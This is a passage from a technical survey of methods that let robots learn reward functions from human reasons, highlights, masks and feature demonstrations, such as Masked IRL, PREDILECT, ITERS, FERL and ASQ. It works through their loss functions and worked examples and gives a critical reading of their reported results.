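In the experiment with two cubes whose colours are swapped after training, Hwang and colleagues compared their method with an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' loss. Their trajectories have no named features, so they turn both the trajectory and the written reason into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent content. They split the trajectory's embedding into a part that points in the same direction as the reason's and a part at right angles to it. The reward splits accordingly into $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$.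 If the person prefers trajectory $A$ to $B$, the main terms of the loss are

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r_\parallel(B) - r_\parallel(A)\right)} + \lambda \left(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\right)^2$$

The first term is the ranking loss, but only the part of the reward that matches the reason can lower it. The second term penalises any difference in the rest of the reward. A further term prevents the matching part from becoming the whole reward. The adapted baseline instead keeps the ordinary ranking loss and adds a second ranking loss for a separate score along the reason's direction, so the reward itself can still depend on colour.

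After training on two tasks, the learner without reasons was right on 60 per cent of the colour-swapped picking pairs. The adapted baseline, which adds the reason as another label, reached 62 per cent, and the new loss reached 82 per cent. With camera images and four training tasks, the figures were 53, 81 and 96 per cent respectively.

The squared term, like Peng and colleagues' swaps, assumes that whatever the person did not mention makes no difference to the reward. A milder version of the loss only requires the stated reason to account for more of the preference than everything else. It did worse with the cubes, where size is the only reason, but better in a pushing task with four different reasons and a misleading background colour (79 per cent against 71 for the squared version, and 23 with no reasons). The milder version suits the car example better, since a driver who mentions only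 the human may also care about the dog.

A program wrote all of the reasons. Accuracy was still 78 per cent when only a quarter of the picking comparisons came with a reason, which suggests that fewer reasons may be needed. But the program gave the same reason every time, so repeating it added little information, whereas people's reasons vary and are sometimes wrong.

### Marking the steps that mattered

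People cannot name a feature if the state consists of raw sensor readings, but they can point to a moment. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, asks the person to mark the steps in both trajectories that were important for the preference. To compare these marks with the reward network, he computes how strongly the reward at each step $t$ responds to changes in the input. He averages the derivative over slightly altered copies of the input, takes absolute values and adds them up over all features, which gives a single number $\xi_t$. The annotation loss is

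$$L_A = -\sum_t \left[ e_t \log \sigma(\xi_t) + (1-e_t) \log\left(1-\sigma(\xi_t)\right) \right]$$

where $e_t$ is 1 for a marked step and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma(\xi) = 1/(1+e^{-\xi})$. The loss rewards the network for being sensitive at marked steps and insensitive elsewhere. The full objective adds 0.25 times this loss and 0.1 times the sum of all $\xi_t$ to the ranking loss. The last term is there because people usually mark only a few steps.

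Like a saliency map, $\xi_t$ has no sign, and because it is a sum, it doesn't show which feature is responsible. For a linear reward such as the car's, it equals the sum of the absolute weights at every step, whether the step contains a dog or an empty road. The weights (2, 1) and (3, 0) both give 3. Marks can therefore change the overall size of the weights, but they cannot show that the dog matters.

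Karalus tested the method on three simulated walking and running robots, with 700 comparisons per run and no human participants. A program supplied the preferences from the true reward. It chose the marks by analysing which inputs had most influenced an already trained policy, so they reflect why an expert acted, not why anyone preferred the result. According to the anonymous workshop version, *Tell my why*, average reward rose in all three tasks, but the confidence intervals were clearly separate only for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The robots eventually reached the same reward with or without marks, so the gain was in speed. Whether marking saves effort depends on how long a person takes to mark up to 50 steps in each of two clips, which was not measured because a program supplied the marks.

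### Turning a written reason into highlights

Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people explain a preference in their own words and leave finding the moment to software. Their example is a robot that has to reach a star in a corridor without disturbing the people there. GPT-4 receives the explanation and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed. For each feature that the explanation mentions, it returns whether the person approved and whether the value was high or low. "Moved at a slower pace" becomes speed, positive, low. A program then searches the preferred clip for the stretch with the lowest speed and adds it to the positive highlights. The training loss is

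$$L(\theta) = L_D(\theta) - \alpha_+ \sum_{h^+} \sum_{l} \gamma^l R_\theta(s_{j-l}) + \alpha_- \sum_{h^-} \sum_{l} \gamma^l R_\theta(s_{j-l})$$

Here $j$ is the last step of a highlight, and γ gives earlier steps less influence. The two extra terms raise the reward of positive highlights $h^+$ and lower that of negative ones $h^-$. The paper prints both signs reversed, which would contradict its stated aim. The network's output lies between −1 and 1, so the extra terms cannot push the rewards up or down without limit.

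Unlike Karalus's marks, highlights have a sign, but the loss uses the feature's name only to find the stretch to highlight. If a driver explains, "because it stopped for the dog", the program highlights the moment when the car stops for the dog. In the recordings, a human is always there too, so the higher reward for that moment could come from either feature. Holk and colleagues present their method as a remedy for this kind of confusion, yet their loss doesn't distinguish the dog from the human, even though the driver's explanation contains the information needed to do so.

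The first experiments used a programmed oracle that made errors in 10 per cent of its feedback. On two simulated robots, the running robot Cheetah and Reacher, the learner did better from 200 queries with highlights than from 400 plain comparisons. On Cheetah, highlights with the ranking loss produced a total reward of 2,378, compared with 635 without that loss. But the oracle chose the highlights by forward speed in Cheetah and by distance to the target in Reacher. Those quantities make up most of the true reward in the standard versions of these tasks, so the oracle came close to revealing it.

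For the corridor task, 40 people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of clips, half of them with a text box for reasons. The robot's reward levelled off just above 0.8 with reasons and at about 0.6 without. When people had a preference, they gave a reason 61 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller on which feature was meant in 86 per cent of cases, on whether the person approved in 77 per cent and on whether the feature was high or low in 80 per cent. About 12 per cent of the features it returned were ones the person had not mentioned. These figures may rest on very few cases, since the three rates of agreement match 30, 27 and 28 out of 35. Errors about approval are the most harmful, because they lower the reward of a stretch that the person liked.

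### Correcting a hand-written reward

In all of these methods the reward comes from the comparisons, and the reasons refine it. ITERS, the method in Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, starts from a reward that a programmer has written and that may be wrong. After each round of training, the user watches the agent's ten best trajectories, marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains what is wrong with it. The explanation can be a feature, a sequence of actions or a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". ITERS then creates 10,000 variants of the stretch that keep whatever the explanation mentions and randomise the rest. A network $R_s$ learns from them to predict how often the user has marked such behaviour, and the agent trains on

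$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda R_s(\text{most recent steps})$$

$R_{\text{env}}$ is the programmer's reward. (Gajcin and colleagues print a plus sign but describe the second term as a penalty.)

Suppose the programmer's reward for the car penalises hitting humans but leaves out dogs. When the simulated car hits a dog, the user marks the collision and gives the dog as the reason. The variants all contain the dog, some with a human and some without, so the network learns that the dog alone is enough to make the collision bad. The user doesn't mention humans, but this does no harm here because the programmer's reward still penalises hitting them.

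Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three simulated tasks with a programmed user. In the simplest, a grid world, the reward penalises steps but not turns, so the agent turns on the spot forever. ITERS corrected this after an average of three marks. It needed about four in an inventory task and 123 on a simulated highway, where the user objected to frequent lane changes. In the grid world, a penalty strength of λ = 0.2 worked less well than 0.1, probably because the stronger penalty began to discourage good actions too.

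The number of marks understates the user's work, because the user also has to watch the trajectories. With ten trajectories per round and 50 rounds, a user would have to watch up to 500 trajectories in the grid world or the highway, and in the grid world they would spend nearly all of that time watching behaviour that needs no mark.

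## Masked IRL: language that says which parts of the state matter

People can give reasons for a demonstration as well as for a comparison. Someone might guide a robot arm around a laptop and say, "stay away from the laptop". Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a language model to turn such an instruction into a list of the parts of the state that matter, and train the reward to ignore the rest. (Minyoung Hwang leads this team. Minjune Hwang led the experiments with the two cubes.)

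In Masked IRL, a robot carries a coffee mug across a table that has a laptop on it and a person standing beside it. The state has 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the human and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the scene, considers each number in turn, and returns a mask that marks relevant numbers with a 1 and the rest with a 0. For "stay away from the laptop", the correct mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop and drops the other 13 numbers. The researchers make some of the judgements themselves in the prompt, which explains, for example, that distance to a bulky object such as a human means horizontal distance.

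### The masking loss

A single reward network $r_\theta(s \mid \ell)$ can represent many preferences because it takes both the state $s$ and the instruction $\ell$ as input. A frozen language encoder turns the instruction into a vector, which two small networks use to rescale and shift each part of the state before the reward network computes the reward. Rescaling the human's coordinates by zero would make the reward independent of them. The network is trained with maximum-entropy IRL. The version trained without masks is the main baseline, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL).

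Masked IRL adds a second term:

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\ell,m}\left[\sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j=1}^{19} (1-m_j)\, \left| r_\theta(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r_\theta(s \mid \ell) \right|\right]$$

$$J(\theta) = L_{\text{IRL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{mask}}(\theta)$$

Here $m_j$ is the mask's entry for dimension $j$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state after adding a random number between 0 and 1 to that dimension alone. Any resulting change in the reward adds to the loss if the dimension is irrelevant, but not if it is relevant, because the factor $1-m_j$ is then zero. Hwang and Forsey-Smerek set λ to 10 in simulation and to 1 on the real robot.

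Suppose the state has only three dimensions, the positions along a line of the gripper (0.3), the laptop (0.8) and the human (0.4). In the demonstrations, the arm avoided the laptop by passing close to the human, so the network has learned to reward both. Its reward is the distance to the laptop minus the distance to the human, or 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The mask for "stay away from the laptop" is (1, 1, 0). The table shows what happens when the random number is 0.5.

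| Perturbed dimension | Mask | New reward | Change | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper, 0.3 to 0.8 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Laptop, 0.8 to 1.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Human, 0.4 to 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With λ = 10, this state adds 5 to the objective. The network can remove that penalty by ignoring the human and basing the reward only on the distance to the laptop. But a reward for approaching the laptop would also have a masking loss of zero, as would a constant reward, so the demonstrations have to rule those out.

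For a linear reward, the average penalty is half the sum of the absolute weights on the irrelevant dimensions. The masking loss therefore resembles Ross and colleagues' penalty, but it uses a finite step instead of a derivative, so the learner doesn't have to differentiate twice.

### Why the penalty is soft

Hwang and Forsey-Smerek also use a simpler baseline, explicit masking, which sets the irrelevant inputs to zero. It differs visibly from Masked IRL when the language model makes a mistake.

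If GPT-4o wrongly masks out the laptop's position, explicit masking always sets that position to zero. The network then cannot distinguish between the gripper touching the laptop and being half a metre away, and further demonstrations with the same mask do not help. With the soft penalty, the network still receives the laptop's position. Using it incurs an average penalty of 0.5λ for this state, and training keeps the laptop in the reward if doing so improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than the penalty. With λ = 10, however, a wrong mask will probably weaken the laptop's influence considerably. The soft penalty works best when GPT-4o's mistakes vary, because the same instruction then has a correct mask on other demonstrations. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake every time, each new demonstration also adds a penalty for using the laptop's position.

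The opposite mistake is to keep the human in the mask when the instruction is "stay away from the laptop". Neither method then removes the false cue, so the learner is no better than LC-RL at ignoring the human.

### Working out what "stay away" refers to

People often leave out part of an instruction. "Stay away" doesn't name the object, and "table" doesn't specify whether to keep close to it or avoid it. The demonstration can supply what is missing, but the distances in it are hard to interpret on their own, since a mug may pass far from the laptop only because the goal lies in the other direction.

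Masked IRL clarifies an ambiguous instruction such as "stay away" by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same start and goal. Suppose the shortest path passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and 60 from the human, and the demonstration passes 40 from the laptop and 55 from the human. The detour changed the distance to the laptop far more, so "stay away" probably refers to the laptop. GPT-5 receives the instruction and both trajectories as tables of numbers, and returns one or two complete commands. GPT-4o then produces masks from these commands. The idea of contrasting demonstrations with ordinary robot behaviour comes from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a learner has to find out which features are relevant before it can work out how they determine the reward.

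The comparison helps little if the shortest path already does what the person wants. A detour can also take the mug away from two objects at once, and the model may then return a separate command for each object.

### Results on 242 simulated preferences

The simulated people care about up to five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the human and the human's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature has a weight of +1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 preferences, excluding the all-zero one. Hwang and Forsey-Smerek generated 1,000 trajectories by adding smooth random deviations to shortest paths, using 20 arrangements of objects, 10 start and goal pairs per arrangement, and five trajectories per pair. They trained on 40 preferences and then fine-tuned on 30 others, so the simulated "test" preferences were not entirely new to the network. They measured the win rate, which is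 the share of trajectory pairs in which the learned reward prefers the same trajectory as the true reward. They ran each method with five random seeds, and used both GPT-4o's masks and perfect masks from an oracle.

Masked IRL matched or beat LC-RL with both perfect masks and GPT-4o's masks, whether the preference involved few features or many. Explicit masking also beat LC-RL with perfect masks, but it did badly with GPT-4o's masks and got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. The paper suggests that GPT-4o sometimes dropped relevant inputs. That is plausible, but the paper reports mask accuracy only for instructions about a single feature, and GPT-4o never dropped a relevant input for those when the wording was clear. If the explanation is right, the mistakes must come from longer instructions.

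*Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu, used a state of nine numbers and defined the loss with a squared difference. With a separate network for each preference, masking helped most when only one feature mattered, and the gain shrank as the number of relevant features rose to five. This is expected, because a mask has less to exclude when more features matter. Of the 242 preferences, 112 involve four or five features.

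The abstract of *Masked IRL* claims gains of up to 15 per cent with up to 4.7 times less data. The data figure applies only to simulation, where, according to the project page, Masked IRL matches the performance of LC-RL with up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. The reduction is much smaller compared with explicit masking, which needs at most 33 per cent more demonstrations than Masked IRL.

The 15 per cent figure appears only in the abstract, which applies it to both simulation and the real robot. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes it as how much more often the method identified users' preferences than comparable baselines did. It is probably a relative gain, like other percentages in the paper, so a win rate of 70 per cent would rise to about 80 per cent. When Masked IRL uses 4.7 times less data than LC-RL, it performs about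 as well as LC-RL, not 15 per cent better.

### The test with vague instructions

For this test, Hwang and Forsey-Smerek used six preferences (being close to or far from the table, the laptop or the human), with ten demonstrations for each. The instructions left out either the object or the relation. GPT-5 suggested an average of 1.12 commands per instruction, and its suggestions included the correct command 76.4 per cent of the time. A single random guess would be right about 42 per cent of the time, if half of the instructions omit one of three objects and half omit one of two relations.

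The next table shows the quality of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of kept inputs that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant inputs that the mask keeps, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The paper states that clarification improves all three measures, but recall fell slightly, by about as much as chance variation would explain. If the drop is real, it may be because a mask for a bare "stay away" can keep every object, including the right one, while a mask for a wrongly clarified command drops the right one.

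On test preferences, clarification raised the win rate of every method. Masked IRL with clarified instructions did best, 21.4 per cent better than LC-RL with vague ones, but that comparison changes both the loss and the instructions. The baseline also could not have done well, because a reward that depends only on the state and the words "stay away" must be the same whether the person means the table or the laptop. The researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers. In the workshop version, Masked IRL had a win rate of 63.1 per cent on vague instructions, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

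### The real robot

Two experts guided a real robot arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. (MIT AeroAstro reports 50 demonstrations.) On preferences absent from training, Masked IRL had a higher win rate than the baselines, and its rewards varied less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant dimensions. The second result is weak evidence because the masking loss trains the network for almost exactly this kind of stability.

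The regret figures are more useful. For each preference, the robot chose the test trajectory with the highest learned reward, and regret is the gap between that trajectory's true reward and the highest true reward available. Masked IRL's average regret was 59.4 per cent lower than LC-RL's with perfect masks and 44.8 per cent lower with GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's masks gave about three-quarters of the benefit of perfect ones. But the robot chose from a fixed set of trajectories, which contained few of the unusual states where policies went wrong in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

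### Dividing weight among the features that remain

A mask can rule out one of the self-driving car's four candidate rules. If the driver says, "stop for humans and dogs", the mask drops plastic bags, so the car no longer stops for every object. But the mask keeps both the human and the dog, so the weights (−2, −1), (−3, 0) and (−5, +2) all have a masking loss of zero. If the driver mentions only the human, the loss pushes the dog's weight towards zero, as Peng and colleagues' swapped pairs do.

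The experiments could hardly have revealed the first of these problems, because every feature that mattered to the simulated people had a weight of the same size. The experiments also treat unmentioned features as irrelevant, which is risky outside the simulation. Someone who says "stay away from the laptop" while the robot carries coffee is probably worried about spills. But the mask for that instruction drops the gripper's rotation, so the masking loss trains the reward to ignore whether the mug is upright.

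Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, from the same laboratory, ask language models for more than a mask. A person corrects a car or a robot arm by hand and comments at the same time. One model call produces the mask. A second proposes a change $\mu_i$ to the weight of each feature and states how confident it is. The weight then changes by

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2\, \Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\, \sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

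where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the correction changed the feature, $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the model is confident, and $\Lambda_i$ is large for features outside the mask, which keeps their weights nearly fixed.

Suppose both of the car's weights start at zero, and the driver brakes for a human with a dog. Braking lowers both features by 1. With $\Lambda = 1$ for both, a mask alone gives the weights (−1, −1), because the two features changed by the same amount. Now suppose the driver adds that the human matters twice as much as the dog, and the model proposes changes of −2 and −1 with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The weights become (−1.91, −1.00), close to the intended ones.

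Abi Nader and colleagues also tested a version with only the mask. In a simulated arm task, the error in the weights was 0.102 with corrections alone, 0.100 with the mask and 0.044 with the full method. Steering the arm round an obstacle also moved it away from the goal, and a mask that keeps both features cannot separate the two. The mask helped much more in a driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, where it cut the error from 0.59 to 0.30. The full method cut it to 0.08.

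Their simulated comments corresponded directly to features, and language alone did about as well as language with corrections. But in a study with 15 non-expert drivers, people said things like "move to the right lane", which matches no feature, and combining language with corrections gave significantly lower error than using either alone. Masked IRL has no comparable test with ordinary users. Its simulated instructions are built from the true features, and experts recorded the real demonstrations.

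### When the language model guesses the intent

A mask reflects the language model's interpretation of an instruction, which may not be what this particular person meant. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) relies even more on the language model's interpretation. The model compares demonstrations with shortest paths to infer a general intent, such as "pack art supplies" from a demonstration with a paintbrush. When the robot encounters new objects, the model classifies each one as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. The robot then treats modelling clay as if it were the paintbrush and treats a toothbrush as a distraction, without any change to the learned reward.

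In tests with more than 50 unseen objects, *GIFT* predicted preferences between trajectories better than methods that matched objects by appearance or description. It beat the next-best method by 20 per cent in packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7 per cent in two simpler tasks. The comparison included a language model that matched objects without first inferring an intent, and it often missed relevant ones. Inferring the intent therefore helps beyond what general knowledge about objects provides.

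However, the paintbrush also fits the intent "set aside painting supplies", which would exclude the clay. The demonstration does not determine which intent is right, just as the car's recordings do not determine the weights. Amin and colleagues concede that the model's intents vary unpredictably in how general they are, and that *GIFT* cannot abstain when it is uncertain. Both *GIFT* and Masked IRL need someone to list the objects or the parts of the state. The Masked IRL team plans to add cameras so the robot can pick out the relevant objects itself.

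Other approaches rely less on the language model's guess. *TransMASK* (2026) learns which parts of the state matter from the gradients of imitation learning, without asking a language model. But those gradients come from the demonstrations, so the method cannot separate a human from a dog that always appears beside the human. *ELEMENTAL* (2025) combines language with visual demonstrations and uses IRL to balance the feature weights, which a mask does not set. This requires demonstrations that vary the features separately. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a language model to narrow down the features that probably matter, then asks the person for new demonstrations of the features that the first demonstrations left unclear.

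## Asking for demonstrations about one feature: FERL and ASQ

A language model can predict that the laptop matters, but only the person knows how close the mug may come to it. The robot can learn this by asking the person for short demonstrations about that one feature. FERL (feature expansive reward learning) does this when the robot lacks the feature, and ASQ (ambiguity-sensitive querying) does it when the robot has the feature but the original demonstrations didn't cover it adequately. Andreea Bobu, who also worked on Masked IRL, is an author of both.

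### Noticing that a feature is missing

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced FERL, in which a robot arm carries a cup along the path that scores highest under its current reward function. A person who dislikes the path pushes the arm. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot normally treats a push as evidence about the weights. But if the person is pushing the cup away from a laptop and the robot has no feature for laptops, any change to the existing weights would be a mistake.

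The robot detects this with β, the constant that expresses how closely people's choices follow the reward. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate it from each input instead and read it as the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person did. If the input looks unlikely under every set of weights, β comes out low. The journal version of FERL, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, gives a formula for pushes:

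$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\|a_H\|^2 - \|a_H^*\|^2}$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's push, and $a_H^*$ is the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose the only known feature is the cup's height above the table. A push of 10 units down and 1 sideways has a squared strength of 101. A push of 10 straight down would have changed the height by the same amount with a squared strength of 100, so the difference is 1. A push of 1 down and 10 sideways also has a squared strength of 101, but a push of 1 straight down would have changed the height by the same amount with a squared strength of 1. The difference is then 100, and the confidence is a hundredth of its value for the first push. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

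A clumsy push also lowers β, so the robot may look for a feature that does not exist. The opposite error, mistaking a missing feature for noise, is harder to avoid. Bobu and colleagues warn that it can happen when the known features explain an input fairly well even though the person cares about something else. For example, a self-driving car might have a feature for humans but none for dogs. If every stop in its recordings involves a human, the human feature explains them all and β stays high. β would fall only if the driver braked for a dog with no human present.

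### Teaching a feature with traces

To teach the missing feature, the person gives the robot a few feature traces. A trace is a movement along which the feature steadily decreases. For the laptop, the person starts with the gripper directly above it and moves the gripper outwards until the distance feels comfortable. They don't have to assign a number to any position. They also take the robot through states that good demonstrations avoid, such as holding a full cup over the keyboard.

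A neural network $\phi_\psi$ learns the feature from the traces by minimising

$$L(\psi) = L_{\text{ord}}(\psi) + \lambda\, L_{\text{equiv}}(\psi)$$

$$L_{\text{ord}} = \sum_{(s,s')} \log\left(1 + \exp\left[\phi_\psi(s') - \phi_\psi(s)\right]\right)$$

$$L_{\text{equiv}} = \sum_{(s,s')} \left[\log\left(1 + \exp\left[\phi_\psi(s') - \phi_\psi(s)\right]\right) + \log\left(1 + \exp\left[\phi_\psi(s) - \phi_\psi(s')\right]\right)\right]$$

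The first term uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as T-REX does, but compares the value of one feature at two states instead of the total rewards of two trajectories. In each pair, $s$ comes earlier in the trace than $s'$ and should have the higher value. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one set of experiments, yields 741 pairs, so ten traces of that length yield 7,410.

Ordering the states within each trace does not put different traces on the same scale. The network could let the feature fall from 10 to 5 along one trace and from 3 to 0 along another, although both start above the laptop. The second term therefore pairs the starting states of different traces, and also their end states. A pair adds 1.39 to this term if the network gives both states the same value, 1.63 if the values differ by 1, and 3.10 if they differ by 3. Ten traces provide only 90 of these pairs, so in the original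 version Bobu and colleagues repeated each one five times and weighted it ten times as heavily, to keep the ordered pairs from dominating the loss.

The robot then adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero and returns to the push that it could not explain. If $\tau$ is the planned path and $\tau_H$ the path after the push, the new weight changes by

$$\alpha \left(\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\right)$$

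where $\Phi$ is the feature's total along a path and α is the learning rate. (The papers print this with a minus sign, which is right if the weights are costs.) If the planned path had a laptop total of 6, the corrected one has 2 and α is 0.25, the weight goes from 0 to −1. The traces thus define the feature, while the push determines its sign and size.

### FERL with experts and novices

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert teach a real robot arm six features, including distance from the table, keeping the cup upright and staying out of a person's way. They compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Error generally fell with more traces. With ten traces, most learned features closely resembled the true ones. The hardest, which penalises passing between two objects, had only roughly the right shape.

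They then compared whole rewards on three tasks, in each of which the robot had two features and lacked a third. The baseline was a neural network trained on full demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL, and it also had access to the known features. FERL received up to ten traces, and the baseline received up to ten demonstrations, which were longer than the traces. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data and produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal. The baseline's error did not fall steadily as it received more demonstrations.

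The comparison favors FERL because the true reward was a weighted sum of features, as FERL assumes, and the traces taught exactly the missing feature. The baseline had to discover the feature and its weight together. This is the argument for asking about features separately, but it depends on the robot asking at the right moment, and the paper does not report how often the detection step was correct.

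In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds each gave ten traces for each of three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic ruled out using the real robot. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. The difference between users and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on the users' features were more accurate than the baseline's, even though the baseline had expert demonstrations from the real arm. However, experts supplied the pushes that set the weights, and the researchers told the participants which features to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot may not know how to turn what bothered them into a trace, and Bobu and colleagues note that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to teach with traces.

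In the journal version, Bobu and colleagues also test teaching every feature from scratch and then learning the weights from a few demonstrations. They report that this beat the baseline most of the time, though the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

### A cup beside the laptop

A trace can also be ambiguous, because moving the gripper away from the laptop changes the arm's joint positions too, and the network can learn from any of these changes. A full description of the robot and the objects took 97 numbers, and networks trained on it often picked up spurious correlations. Bobu and colleagues cut the description to 36 numbers, then trained on either the 27 for position or the 9 for orientation. A rule that chose between the two automatically was right about 85 per cent of the time. Without this rule, a person has to tell the robot which kind of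 feature it is learning.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, put a cup next to the laptop. The robot had to avoid the laptop but not the cup, and every trace that led away from one also led away from the other. From these traces, FERL and all three models they proposed learned to mark the area around both objects as bad, instead of just the area around the laptop. The mistake became apparent when they moved the laptop for the test.

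They solve this by keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person move an object. If the person shifts the laptop until the replayed motion becomes acceptable, and the cup stays where it was, only the laptop can account for the change. One of their models learned nearly the right feature from such edits. Its input includes each object's type and the gripper's position relative to that object, so moving the laptop to the left changes the input in the same way as moving the gripper to the right. Two models that had to learn these relations marked too wide an area, and FERL could not connect the feature with the laptop. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have yet to run a user study. For the car, the equivalent would be to replay its approach in a simulator after removing the human and leaving the dog.

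### Why neglect looks like indifference

FERL's detection step doesn't help with a feature that the robot already has but has learned badly. Suppose someone demonstrates how to carry coffee across a table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the person doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps they do but had too much else to think about.

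*Robots That Know What to Ask*, in which Merker, Walker and Bobu present ASQ, describes the problem by giving each feature its own β:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

$\theta_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in the person's reward, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the person paid to it while demonstrating. Only their product affects the behaviour, and it is zero if either one is zero. Suppose the person repeatedly chooses between two paths that are identical except that one is further from the laptop, so its laptop feature is higher by 2. The table gives the probability of choosing the further path, before and after the robot draws attention to the laptop.

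| Person | Weight | Attention at first | Further path, before | Further path, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and attends | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cares but neglects it | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Does not care | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before the question, the last two people behave identically, so no number of extra demonstrations would tell them apart. After the question, they behave differently. If the person takes the further path in all five of five demonstrations, it is 17 times as likely that they care as that they don't.

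### Choosing which feature to ask about

ASQ looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations, because someone who attends to a feature tends to keep it near the value they want. The threshold for wide variation depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features, repeatedly draw sets of ten demonstrations, and record each feature's variance within each set. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for when the demonstrator attends to it and one for when they don't.

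For any set $S$ of features that the person may have neglected, Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(S \mid \sigma^2) \propto P(S) \prod_{i \in S} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{neglected}) \prod_{i \notin S} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{attended})$$

and the robot asks about the most probable set. Suppose the observed variance of the laptop distance is four times as likely under neglect as under attention, while the variance of the cup's tilt is five times as likely under attention. If all sets are equally probable beforehand, the robot gives 67 per cent to the laptop alone, 17 to neither, 13 to both and 3 to the tilt alone.

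The prior $P(S)$ comes from a language model, GPT-5.2, which judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. The robot drops the features the model rejects. One reason the researchers give for this filter is that the number of sets grows exponentially, but if the prior treats all sets of the remaining features alike, the formula splits into a separate test for each feature and the robot never has to list the sets. A stronger reason is that features nobody cares about also vary widely, and asking about them would waste the person's time. The prompt helps the model somewhat by mentioning that the cup is fragile and might slip and that a human is right next to the table.

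Because the detector relies on variance, it can also miss a gap in what was taught. *Robots That Know What to Ask* lists features that stay constant during training as one cause of underspecified rewards, but a constant feature has no variance, so the detector would probably count it as well taught. The car's driver always stops, so the recordings never show the car continuing toward a human or a dog. Both features are zero throughout, and ASQ would have no reason to ask about the dog. The detector also assumes that the variances are independent of one another once it is known which features the person attended to, though the researchers acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice.

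### Two sets of demonstrations, two sets of weights

Having chosen a feature, the robot fills in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It then fits one reward to both sets:

$$L = \frac{|D_{\text{init}}|\, L_{\text{init}} + |D_{\text{extra}}|\, L_{\text{extra}}}{|D_{\text{init}}| + |D_{\text{extra}}|}$$

$$L_{\text{init}} = \log Z(\theta, \beta^{\text{init}}) - \sum_i \beta_i^{\text{init}}\, \theta_i\, \bar\phi_i$$

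Here $\bar\phi_i$ is the average total of feature $i$ over the initial demonstrations. $L_{\text{extra}}$ has the same form, with the new demonstrations and $\beta^{\text{extra}}$. Both are the maximum-entropy IRL loss with an attention weight on every feature. The flagged feature gets a low attention weight in the initial set and a high one in the new set, and the other features get the reverse. The gradient for each feature is multiplied by its attention weight, so the initial demonstrations have little influence on the weight of the flagged feature, which was neglected in them, and the new demonstrations have little influence on the weights of the other features.

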